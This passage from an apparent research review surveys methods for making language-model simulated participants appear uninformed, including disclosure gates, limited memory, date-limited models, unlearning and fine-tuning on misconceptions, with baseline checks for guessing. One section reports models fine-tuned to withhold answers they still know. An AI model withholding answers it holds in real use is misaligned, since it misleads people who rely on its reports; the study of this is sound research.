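The 0.8% is far below chance because the shared facts in a hidden profile point to a wrong option, so they mislead participants rather than just leaving them uninformed. If the experimenter with the hundred questions wants readers to start at 50%, the facts she leaves them must favour the right option as often as the wrong one.

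### Releasing a fact only when someone asks

A participant may need to know a fact without revealing it too soon. A simulated customer, for example, should know her order number but give it only when asked. The simplest approach is to put the number in the prompt and tell the model to wait, but capable models often reveal such facts before being asked, as *Flipping the Dialogue* showed with simulated users.

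Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, used a program instead. GPT-5.5 played the customer, but its standing instructions left out the details of its order. A "disclosure gate" supplied each detail only when the agent under test asked for it, so the customer could not volunteer details early.

The gate worked as intended, and no trial failed because the gate withheld a fact the agent had asked for. Preparing the facts was harder. Eight of the 18 customer records didn't match the original tasks, so the researchers had to repair them and rerun 384 trials. A gate also can't stop a model from making things up, and Hsu and Lu warn that a simulated customer may agree to something that isn't in its record.

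The main experiment varied how the agent could access the other knowledge. In one version the agent used the shop's computer systems itself. In another it had to go through a single assistant, and in a third through six assistants who each controlled part of the system and didn't announce which part. Averaged over four OpenAI models, the agent completed 83%, 74% and 45% of the tasks, respectively.

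GPT-5.2's score fell by 63 percentage points when the information was split among six assistants instead of held by one. The scores of the two newest models each fell by only 11 points, which could be chance. The experiment could not detect a difference between the models in any of the six possible pairs when one assistant held everything, but it detected a difference in five pairs when there were six assistants. How the information is divided can therefore determine whether an experiment detects a difference between models.

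However, the six-assistant version changed several other things. For example, the assistants never referred the agent to a colleague, although real staff would. In 72 of the 118 failures in this version, the agent approached the right assistant but never got the information it needed. Hsu and Lu can't tell whether the agent asked badly or the assistant answered badly.

### Readers who remember four facts

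Some participants need to see a text but shouldn't be able to use all of it. Balog and Bakken's simulated pupils were near-perfect, so their Cognitively Bounded User Simulator limits how much of the text a pupil can remember. The model first reads the text and writes down at most C short facts from it, without answering anything. The program then removes the text, and the model answers the question from those facts alone.

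Balog and Bakken tested two reading strategies. In single-pass reading, the pupil reads the text without seeing the questions and keeps four facts. In targeted scanning, the pupil sees a question first and keeps the two facts that seem most relevant. They based these limits on psychological research suggesting that adults can hold about four items in mind and children the same number or fewer.

The table shows the results for two of the six models. The last column is the Pearson correlation between how hard the questions were for the simulated pupils and how hard they were for real pupils.

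| Simulated pupils | Gap from real average | Divergence of scores | Correlation of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, persona prompt | 27.9 points | 0.679 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, single-pass reading | 3.7 points | 0.093 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, targeted scanning | 23.8 points | 0.475 | 0.455 |
| GPT-5.4, persona prompt | 28.7 points | 0.732 | 0.255 |
| GPT-5.4, single-pass reading | 12.9 points | 0.188 | 0.224 |
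| GPT-5.4, targeted scanning | 27.1 points | 0.618 | 0.397 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Other half of real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.006 | 0.895 |

Single-pass reading brought the simulated scores much closer to the pupils' scores. Targeted scanning helped less, since two well-chosen facts are usually enough to answer a question. Balog and Bakken emphasise that targeted scanning best matched which questions pupils found hard, but random guessing did almost as well. This is probably because pupils and guessers both do worst on questions that require ticking exactly the right set of boxes. Single-pass reading did worse than guessing on this measure with all six models, so its simulated pupils made about as many mistakes as real pupils, but often on different questions.

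Another of their tests suggests why. When they had the model pick out twelve facts and kept four at random, the results were about as good as when the model chose the four most important. The results depended on how many facts the pupil kept, not which ones. A real child's memory is less arbitrary, because she remembers what interested her and misunderstands some of the rest.

Removing the text also doesn't remove what the model learned in training. One question was what colour of underwear people in Brazil wear on New Year's Eve to wish for love. A model that had already learned about this custom could answer without remembering anything from the text.

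### A memory that retrieves the wrong things

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI interviewers on simulated people, limited what those people could recall rather than what they could take in. A model wrote 200 memories for each person. Six contained insights that a good interviewer might draw out, and the other 194 had nothing to do with the interview topic.

When the interviewer asks a question, a program converts the question q and each memory m into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then scores each memory by

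cos(q, m) + ε,

where cos(q, m) is higher when the two meanings are more similar, and ε is random noise that is larger for people with poor memories. The model playing the person receives only the five memories with the highest scores, along with the conversation so far and a description of the character. If the noise were so large that similarity no longer mattered, about 86% of searches would find none of the six useful memories.

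This prevents the participant from using a memory that the program failed to find. The memories are invented, so they aren't in the model's weights either. The participant can still use general knowledge about the topic or make up an experience, so the method suits personal recollections better than public facts.

Ivey and colleagues compared the simulation with 15 real studies, in which five AI interviewers spoke to 450 people about three topics. The simulated and real results had an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures, such as how much relevant material an interviewer obtained. The results held up even when a model with four billion parameters played the participants. This is unusually good evidence that a simulation can predict how well a system will work with people. But the comparison tested the simulation as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much the noisy memory contributed.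 Experts who read the transcripts couldn't tell which participants had poor memories, although they could identify the other traits they rated.

### A gatekeeper that decides what the person would know

All these methods change the question or what the model sees. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes letting the model answer freely and screening the result. The tandem model pairs a base model, of the kind that Naous and colleagues started from, with a second model trained as an assistant. The base model writes what the person says, and the assistant model supervises it.

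In the version Kang and colleagues tested, the supervisor only chose the best of several candidate replies. This made conversations more lifelike but did not control knowledge. To control knowledge, they suggest that the supervisor estimate the probability that someone with the person's background would know a fact used in the reply, and accept the reply with that probability. Otherwise the base model would have to answer again without using the fact. They say they are still exploring this approach, and they report no results for it.

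If the base model always knows the answer, and is right with probability g when it has to answer again, the person's chance of being right is

p + (1 − p)g.

With two options, g should be 0.5, as it would be for someone guessing. But the second attempt depends on an instruction to ignore a fact, and capable models often fail to follow such instructions, so g could be much higher. It could also be too low. If the supervisor rejected correct answers until the model gave a wrong one, g would be 0, and the person would do worse than someone who knew nothing.

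The supervisor's estimate of p may be no more reliable, because the models Acquaye and colleagues tested were very poor at estimating what share of pupils would answer a question correctly.

An experiment on advice adds another complication, because each reader answers twice, before and after the advice. If p is 0.4 and the supervisor makes a fresh random decision each time, 24% of readers will appear to learn the fact even if the advice is blank, and another 24% will appear to forget it. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to make the decision once for each reader and fact, and record it. The supervisor would also have to judge whether a correct answer after the advice came from the advice or from the model's own knowledge. The experiment is meant to find this out, so the supervisor's guess could determine the result.

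### One question, four methods

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an adviser can teach a retired bus driver that aluminium melts at a lower temperature than copper. A capable model playing the driver can already answer correctly. The table shows how often we would expect the simulated drivers to be right before any advice, under some simple assumptions.

| Method | What the driver has to work with | Expected score |
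|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | The real question | About 100% |
| Invented facts | Two made-up metals, dorrium and velite | 50% |
| Split clues | "Dorrium melts before sarn" | 67% |
| Limited memory | Four facts from a page of 20 about the made-up metals | 60% |
| Gatekeeper | The real question, with p = 0.4 | 70% |

Drivers can still score above chance when the clues are split between them. Suppose the question is whether dorrium melts before velite. One driver knows that dorrium melts before a third metal, sarn, and another knows that sarn melts before velite. Neither clue is enough to settle the question, but if all orders of the three metals are equally likely, each clue makes it two-thirds likely that dorrium melts before velite. A driver who reasons well will be right 67% of the time over many such questions. To bring this down to 50%, the experimenter would have to include as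 many questions where the clue suggests the wrong answer as questions where it suggests the right one.

In the table's limited-memory case, one of the 20 facts is assumed to give the answer, and the driver keeps four at random. He has a 20% chance of keeping the answer and otherwise guesses with a 50% chance of being right, so his expected score is 60%. If he needed two separate facts, such as the two melting points, he would keep both only 3% of the time and score about 52%. If the made-up metals were replaced with aluminium and copper, limiting memory would not help, because the model could answer without the page.

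The gatekeeper's score is 70% if the model guesses whenever the supervisor rejects its answer. If the instruction to ignore the fact works only half the time, the score rises to 85%. If the supervisor accepts only wrong answers on the second attempt, the score falls to 40%.

The gatekeeper is the least dependable of the four methods, but it is the only one that keeps the real question. A real driver who never learned the melting points might still remember ruining an aluminium pan on the stove. He could use that memory to judge the adviser's argument, but he has no such experience of a made-up metal like dorrium. The effect measured with made-up metals may therefore differ from the effect of similar advice about real ones.

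None of these methods removes the model's ability to reason. This is an advantage for the driver, who is supposed to lack a fact but still be able to follow an explanation. With the invented metals, a capable model could start at 50% and still understand a four-step argument that a small model might not follow.

Withholding facts can make a capable model uninformed, but it doesn't reduce the model's reasoning ability, which is a serious limitation when simulating a ten-year-old. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their simulated pupils choose and record facts more accurately than a child would, and can still rule out unlikely options when they don't remember the answer.

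## Can a model be trained not to know?

Telling a model to forget facts leaves them in its weights, and they can still show up in its answers. In *Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025), language models simulated American households forecasting inflation and house prices. Even under strict date limits, the models occasionally referred to major events from after the cutoff, and reasoning models leaked a great deal. Researchers have also tried the more drastic remedy of changing the weights, by leaving knowledge out of the original training, removing it afterwards, or training finished models on people's mistakes.

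### Models trained only on old text

A model can't learn how an event turned out from text written before it happened. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes two series of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, that rely on this. For each year from 2000 on, the researchers continued training the previous year's model on text from the new year. An experimenter who wanted readers ignorant of the 2008 financial crisis could use the 2006 version.

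ChronoGPT-Instruct is an instruction-following model with 1.55 billion parameters and 26 yearly versions, from 1999 to 2024. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists it alongside a similar series, DatedGPT-Instruct, with 1.34 billion parameters and 12 versions, from 2013 to 2024.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checks for leaked knowledge by having models name the winners of US presidential elections. The table shows some of the answers, several of them cut off. In the first row, each answer comes from a model version whose training text ended before that election.

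| Model | 2000 | 2008 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct, latest version before each election | Bill Clinton | George W. | John F. | elect2019: | Joe Biden |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct, 1999 version | Bill Clinton | Bill Clinton | Clinton | Obama | John F. |
| Llama 3.2 3B | George W. | Barack Obama | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | R. |

Neither ChronoGPT row contains a correct winner, while Llama named the winner of every election before its cutoff. In three of the five elections, the up-to-date ChronoGPT model named the sitting president, which is a sensible answer when the result is unknown.

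The 1999 version answered "Obama" for 2020, a name it could hardly have learned from text written in the 1990s. The answer breaks off at the start of a new line, as if the model were continuing a list, so the name may have come from the prompt. But even if the name were a leak, the answer would still count as a success on the test, because Obama didn't win in 2020.

Later facts can reach the model through misdated documents or through the examples that teach it to follow instructions.

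These models are small partly because there isn't enough old text. A 2022 DeepMind study gave a rule of thumb that developers make the best use of a fixed amount of computing when they train on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. At that rate, a model the size of ChronoGPT-Instruct needs about 31 billion tokens, and one with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 trillion. Much less reliably dated, digitised text survives from before 2000 than from the years since. Developers can reuse the same text, but the model gains less each time. A yearly series also multiplies the computing required, because each version has to be trained separately.

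Date-limited models therefore tend to have the usual weaknesses of small models. ChronoGPT-Instruct is less than half the size of Gemma 3 4B, which became less accurate after reading debates.

An older commercial model avoids some of these weaknesses. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) mainly used GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*. The model's training data ends in September 2021, before the surge in British inflation. They gave it the kind of price information people had at the time and compared its answers with a Bank of England survey. GPT-3.5 Turbo is more capable than the date-limited models, but its weights aren't public, so researchers can use it only while OpenAI offers it.

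A date limit also removes only recent knowledge. Even the 1999 version of ChronoGPT could have learned that aluminium melts at a lower temperature than copper. For most of the hundred questions, the experimenter would instead need to remove particular facts.

### Training a fact out again

Unlearning is further training that is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, such as a sentence stating aluminium's melting point. Ordinary training changes the weights to reduce −ln p, which makes the text more likely. Gradient ascent does the opposite for a "forget set" of unwanted text, while training continues normally on a "retain set" that is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The training therefore minimises

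−ln p(retain) + ln p(forget).

The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of the unwanted text from 10% to 1% lowers the term by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. Training therefore keeps pushing the weights to change, however unlikely the text becomes.

Negative preference optimization replaces that term with one that levels off. In its standard form, it minimises

(2/β) ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

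where p₀ is the probability of the unwanted text before unlearning and β is a setting chosen by the researcher. With β = 1, this starts at 1.39. It falls to 0.19 when p is a tenth of its original value and to 0.02 when p is a hundredth, so there is little left to gain from pushing further.

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that both methods are often still unstable, especially with larger datasets, and can damage the model's command of language. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also say that existing methods make models significantly less useful in general. An experimenter who chose a capable model for its reasoning could lose some of that reasoning along with the facts.

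Unlearning can also overshoot. If training keeps lowering the probability of the right answer to a two-option question, the model will start to prefer the wrong one and score below 50% on such questions. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to stop at the right moment for every question. She would need the answer key to do that, so the model would be imitating a guesser.

Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, object that current unlearning methods train on the information they are supposed to remove. They are mainly concerned with private data, and warn that training on it could reinforce the model's exposure to it. An experimenter who used these methods to make a model unlearn her 100 answers would have to put the answers in its training data.

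### What unlearning did to a simulated survey

Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026) describes a paper, "Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?", in which Ami Dalloul and M. Pfeifer tried to use unlearning on simulated people. They compared five models with three surveys of inflation expectations, including the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations.

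In 2020, the median American in that survey expected inflation of about 3% over the following year, and the median simulated American did too. But real answers ranged from about −25% to +27%, while 95% of a Llama 3 model's answers fell within a range of two percentage points. Detailed personas based on census data didn't widen the model's range, and neither did instructions to ignore later events or not to look up statistics. Dalloul and Pfeifer think the models were recalling published figures.

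They therefore tried to remove those figures from Llama 3.1 8B. The forget set contained official monthly inflation data and the published averages from two of the surveys, and the retain set contained individual survey responses. The table shows how far the simulated answers were from the most common answer.

| Respondents | Exactly the most common answer | More than 3 points away |
|---|---|---|
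| Llama with prompts only | 92% | 0% |
| Llama after gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| Llama after negative preference optimization | 37% | 43% |
| People | – | 44% |

Both methods produced about the right share of distant answers, but the simulated answers were still more concentrated overall than people's, and their average was a little too high.

Dalloul and Pfeifer then used 30,000 personas to simulate an experiment by Olivier Coibion and co-workers that resembles the one with the hundred questions. People stated the inflation rate they expected, read economic information such as past inflation or the Federal Reserve's 2% target, and stated their expectation again. A control group received no information.

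The original Llama's personas made practically the same revisions whatever they had read. So did the personas after negative preference optimization, even though that method had given a realistic spread of answers. Only the gradient-ascent version's revisions varied with the information. In a group containing 80% of its personas, four kinds of information about monetary policy lowered expectations by roughly as much as they had in people. An experimenter who checked only the spread of answers could easily have picked the version that didn't respond to the information.

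The gradient-ascent version also got some differences between groups wrong. It gave the highest average expectation to personas with a college education, contrary to the pattern in people.

### Did the model forget, or learn to answer like people?

The retain set may also explain the wider spread. While the researchers were training Llama away from official statistics, they were also training it on individual responses, which vary a lot. Training on those responses could have widened the spread without removing any knowledge.

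*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) suggests this is a real possibility. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned four models on people's answers to three opinion surveys, with no unlearning. They then compared how often simulated respondents gave the same answer as each other with how often real respondents did. The ideal ratio was 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every combination of model and survey.

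Practice with human responses does not so easily explain why only the gradient-ascent version reacted to information, because both versions had a retain set. The method of unlearning made some difference, but we can't tell from that whether the figures were gone.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge from the model or only to suppress its effects on behaviour. Divergence decoding, the method used in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), is a clear case of suppression because it leaves the large model's weights unchanged. It uses two small models, one fine-tuned on text to forget and the other on text to retain. Roughly, when the first favours a word much more than the second does, the method makes the large model less likely to choose that word.

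The test had Gemma 27B choose airline stocks, a task in which it tended to rely on the airlines' older reputations. The "forget" model was trained on reports on Southwest and United from 2014–2016, and the "retain" model on reports from 2022–2024. The method reduced Gemma's bias towards the older reputations. It needs little compute and preserves the large model's general abilities, but anyone can restore the original behaviour by switching off the two small models.

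Methods that do change the weights may also leave some of the knowledge in the model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists resistance to relearning as an open problem. Relearning is further training that restores the removed knowledge. A simulated reader gets only advice, which is a weaker test of unlearning than further training, but a hint in the advice might still revive a fact.

### Teaching a model one mistake

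Researchers can also train a model to make a particular error without removing its knowledge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with algebra in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*. Some pupils multiply only the first term when they expand a bracket, so they turn 5x = 2(x + 6) into 5x = 2x + 6 and get x = 2 instead of 4.

The researchers wrote a program that generates equations and solves them step by step, either correctly or with one of 20 such misconceptions. They used its solutions to fine-tune three models with four to eight billion parameters each. A simulated pupil passed if it made the chosen mistake on at least 90% of the problems where the misconception applied and solved at least 90% of the others correctly.

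Models trained only on mistakes overapplied the misconception and got other problems wrong as well. Mixing in correct solutions fixed this, even when only a quarter of the examples were correct. Models that saw only the wrong final answers, without the worked steps, never acquired the misconception, however many examples they had.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on ten misconceptions at once, to represent a tutor who knows the mistakes pupils make. These models could reproduce each mistake and still solve the problems correctly when asked. The training had therefore added faulty methods and taught the models when to use them, without removing the correct method.

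That may be enough for an experiment in which the pupil only takes a test. It is less useful for testing a tutor, because a simulated pupil could pass and still abandon its mistake after any feedback, as Do and colleagues' prompted pupils often did.

Real training data would also be hard to find. For the models that learned ten misconceptions, 5 to 80 examples of each were too few, and that is about what a classroom might provide. School records usually contain only final answers. Some mistakes are much easier to teach than others. In an earlier study, *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024), a model reproduced one misconception 94.5% of the time after only 100 examples, but other misconceptions were harder to teach.

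### One simulator for each pupil

Most people's mistakes don't follow a single rule, so other researchers train models on people's actual answers. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites work that fine-tuned models on about 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in social-science studies. On experiments outside the training data, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters had 30% and 26% less prediction error than GPT-4o.

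Nobody has enough responses from one pupil to train a model on those alone, so Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained in two stages. They first trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pooled records of 100 to 200 people, so that it learned the mistakes they shared. They then trained a separate copy on each person's records, which ranged from about 73 examples for a learner of English to 1,000 for a chess player. This produced 60 simulators in three subjects.

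The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 1 on fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity measures how well it reproduces the real person's choices, such as a chess move or the option picked in a maths question. Responsiveness measures how often it corrects a wrong answer after guidance from a tutor. The researchers compared the simulators with GPT-5.4 prompted with each person's profile.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
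|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

Fidelity improves a lot for chess but only a little for maths. In one chess position, three players each made a different move. StudentSim predicted all three moves correctly, while GPT-5.4 got all three wrong.

The responsiveness scores don't show that the simulators learn as people do, because they compare the simulators' answers after guidance with the correct answers, not with what the real people said. For chess and maths, there is no record of what people said after the guidance, because a language model wrote it for the study and the players and pupils never saw it. A pupil who corrected 92% of her mistakes after a single explanation would be remarkably easy to teach, but the measure gives simulators higher scores for doing this.

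Yang and colleagues defend the choice because they want to use the simulators to train tutors, and a tutor would learn nothing from a simulator that ignored guidance. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in the hundred-question experiment such a reader would exaggerate the benefit of good advice. We also don't know how it would respond to the 20 wrong recommendations, since all the guidance in its training led to the right answer.

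The researchers trained a chess tutor with StudentSim, rewarding explanations that led the simulator to a better move. They used the simulator's first-stage version, which represents players in general. Eight experienced players rated the tutor's explanations and found no misleading factual error in 90.5% of them, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the pupil and 75.7% for one without this training. They rated the three tutors' teaching quality at 3.31, 3.08 and 2.99 out of 5, respectively.

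These results can't be attributed entirely to a more realistic pupil. Unlike the GPT-5.4 reward, the StudentSim reward also penalised explanations for misdescribing the board and rewarded the intended teaching style. That penalty could explain much of the improvement in accuracy. The study also relied on experts' opinions of the explanations and didn't test whether learners improved.

### Models that withhold an answer they know

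Training can make a model appear ignorant without removing any of its knowledge. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version learned the reactions of someone who held one belief about themselves, such as that they were incapable or that they were capable.

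They then gave three of the models 817 multiple-choice questions from a test of common misconceptions, with "I don't know" as an extra option. In the table, the "I don't know" columns show the average probability of choosing that option, counting only questions that both versions answered correctly without it. (The Llama figures come from one of three training runs.)

| Model | "I don't know", incapable | "I don't know", capable | Correct without that option, incapable | Correct without that option, capable |
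|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 3.1% | 54.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 62.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 63.4% | 65.2% |

Across all the training runs, the incapable versions were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as their counterparts to choose "I don't know", but both retained about equally many answers. The incapable versions had learned to withhold answers they still had. They hadn't simply copied the phrase from their training examples, where it appeared in only four of the 343 incapable replies.

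Both versions in the comparison were trained, so part of the difference may come from the capable versions answering too readily. A persona description in the prompt also made the incapable versions of Llama and Gemma choose "I don't know" more often, but it had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B.

If the hundred-question experiment allowed "I don't know" as an answer, readers like these would have a low baseline because they abstained. An adviser who merely encouraged them to answer would raise their scores, and it would look as if the advice had taught them something. If readers had to choose one of two options, the incapable reader would do about as well as the capable one.

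The trained belief also affected later behaviour. After being told that an answer to a maths problem was wrong, the incapable versions were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop trying. That might suit a simulation of a discouraged pupil, but not one of a confident pupil who lacks a particular fact.

### Testing simulators on the people they stand for

In most of these studies, researchers judge a simulator by how closely its answers match human data. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, instead tested whether simulated users helped them build an assistant that real people preferred. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant in conversation with different simulated users, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They prompted some simulators to play a user and fine-tuned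 another on real users' messages, as in *Flipping the Dialogue*.

In a test with 283 people, each participant worked on a piece of writing with two assistants and chose the better reply at every turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the simplest role-played user to the original assistant 50.6% of the time, so the training had no detectable benefit. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-played user 57.3% of the time.

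An experimenter who used the same role-played user for training and testing could have missed this difference. When the role-played user did the testing, automated judges gave the two trained assistants almost the same score, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. When the fine-tuned user did the testing, the assistant trained with role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5.

Making the simulator larger helped only when it had been fine-tuned on human data. On a benchmark of real users' requests, automated judges compared each trained assistant with the original. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the comparisons. Larger and newer role-playing simulators brought no significant improvement. The fine-tuned simulators' usefulness therefore did not come from their small size.

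Of the assistants trained with role-played users, people tried only the one trained with the simplest version. On the benchmark, starting with a real user's first message and adding a persona raised the role-play result from 55.4% to 61.3%, compared with 68.4% for the fine-tuned simulator of the same size. Better role-play might therefore have narrowed the gap in the test with people.

The advantage on the benchmark was largest for creative writing and wasn't statistically significant for maths or programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on tasks with a correct answer depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, and less on how it works with the user. If their fine-tuned simulator played a reader in the hundred-question experiment, it might sound much more like a retired bus driver and still answer the questions correctly.

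## How can an experimenter check that a participant does not know the answer?

The experimenter can first run a closed-book baseline, in which the participant answers the questions without help. Suppose she has written 200 two-option questions for her advice experiment, and a small model playing the reader gets 106 of them right, or 53%. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a reader who knows many of the answers can also score 53%.

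### Correcting the baseline for guessing

Let a be the reader's accuracy, c the chance of guessing right and k the share of answers the reader knows. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, then a = k + (1 − k)c, which rearranges to

k = (a − c)/(1 − c).

With a = 0.53 and c = 0.5, k is 0.06. The reader knows 12 of the 200 answers and guesses the other 188, getting 94 of those right. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of marking methods, traces the same correction to 1920, when examiners subtracted the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. Here, 106 right answers minus 94 wrong ones also gives 12.

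The estimate is imprecise with 200 questions. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 46% to 60%, so the interval for k runs from below zero to about 0.20. The experimenter can't rule out that her reader already knows a fifth of the answers, which would shrink any effect she measures by a fifth. She would need about 1,500 two-option questions to reduce the margin of error for k to 0.05.

More options help because they make lucky guesses rarer. With four options, about 500 questions give the same margin. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of several questions. Five four-option questions share one list of 20 options, so a random guess at any one question is right 5% of the time. Pooling also makes it harder for a model to find an answer by ruling out three bad alternatives.

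Guessing also makes learning look smaller than it is. If advice raises the share of answers a reader knows from 6% to 46% on two-choice questions, the reader's score rises only from 53% to 73%, because it was already guessing half of the newly learned answers correctly. *Guessing and Forgetting*, by Cor and Sood, corrects for this with a statistical model that assumes people don't lose knowledge between the two tests. That assumption is reasonable after a lesson, but not after misleading advice, which can make a reader abandon an answer it knew.

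### When wrong answers aren't guesses

The correction assumes that a reader guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, but a reader with a misconception answers consistently. If it believes that heavier metals always melt at higher temperatures, it will wrongly answer every time that lead melts at a higher temperature than aluminium.

Suppose the reader knows 60 of the 200 answers, has misconceptions that lead it to the wrong answer on 48, and guesses the other 92. It gets 60 + 46 = 106 right, the same as before. The formula again gives k = 0.06, but the true value is 0.30. In general, if m is the share of questions on which a misconception leads to the wrong answer, the formula estimates

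k − mc/(1 − c).

With two options, this is k − m, so knowledge and misconceptions cancel out. If many of the simulated readers share the misconception, averaging their scores won't reveal it.

A participant can also beat chance without knowing the answers. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) warns that badly written questions contain shortcuts, and suggests testing for them by showing a model only the options. For example, if the right option is usually the longer of the two, a model could score well above 50% without seeing the questions. The experimenter should rewrite such questions before testing what the model knows.

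### How choosing questions can create a gain

If the reader gets 106 questions right and the experimenter keeps only the 94 it got wrong, its score on those can appear to improve without any help. In the simple case where it knows 12 answers and guesses the rest, all 94 were unlucky guesses, so its score on them starts at 0%. When she asks them again, the reader guesses again and gets about 47 right, an apparent gain of 50 points.

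Choosing between prompts can cause the same problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that write several versions of an instruction and keep the one with the best score on a small set of questions. That score overstates how well the instruction works on new questions. Similarly, if an experimenter tries ten persona prompts and keeps the one with the lowest baseline, that baseline tends to understate the participant's accuracy on new questions. If the true accuracy with every prompt is 60% and she tests each on 100 questions, the lowest of ten independent results will typically be about 52 or 53%.

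Removing the questions the reader can already answer is safer than keeping only the ones it missed. The experimenter can ask each question ten times in fresh conversations, swapping the order of the options in half of them. Random guessing will be right all ten times on only about one question in 1,024, so removing the questions the reader always gets right will remove the 12 known answers and probably none of the 188 guesses. If the reader sometimes gets a known answer wrong, she could also remove questions it gets right nine times out of ten, but this would remove about two guessed questions as well.

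Unless the experimenter swaps the options, a model that always picks the first one will appear to know half of the answers. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) applies a strict version of this rule and counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options.

A model may choose the right answer all ten times without knowing it, because it favours that option for no good reason. Such preferences should be wrong about as often as they are right, so the number of questions the model always gets wrong roughly estimates how many it always gets right by luck. If it gets 42 questions right every time and 30 wrong every time, perhaps only 12 of the 42 reflect knowledge. But some of the 30 could be misconceptions, in which case it knows more than 12.

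After choosing the questions, the experimenter needs to ask them again and use the new score as the baseline, not the answers she used to choose them. The guesser then scores about 50% both before and after useless advice, as it should.

### What happens when nobody helps

The experimenter needs an untreated control group, whose members answer twice with no help in between, because even a fresh baseline can't show how much readers would change their answers without advice.

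Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, measured this on six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, they either asked it to double-check its answer or inserted six neutral lines such as "Please review the question carefully." Neither addition suggested an answer.

| Inserted text | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
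|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral lines | 19.7% | 9.6% |

At these rates of changing answers, a reader that starts with 50 right answers out of 100 would finish with about 49 after the request and 45 after the neutral lines. Advice that left the score at 50 would therefore have helped by about 5 points compared with neutral text of similar length, although a before-and-after comparison would show no effect.

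Only 7.6% of the wrong answers became right. This is far fewer than in the guessing example because Hu and Qu's models saw their first answer and then gave their most probable answer instead of a random one. *Not One Belief* (2026) also finds that asking again doesn't correct wrong answers. The artificial gain from choosing missed questions is therefore largest when the model doesn't see its earlier answers and samples new ones at random.

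When an experiment tests a tutor, the control also has to match the rest of the conversation. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a matched control for studies of how models respond to pressure, which replays the same transcript without the user's objection. An experimenter could likewise replay a tutoring transcript without the tutor's help. She should also measure the baseline partway through a conversation, because Xu and colleagues' simulated pupils often revealed more there than on single questions.

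### Answers a model holds but doesn't give

A model can fail all of these tests and still have stored the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. They also trained a truth probe, like the ones Sturgeon and colleagues used, to judge whether a proposed answer is correct.

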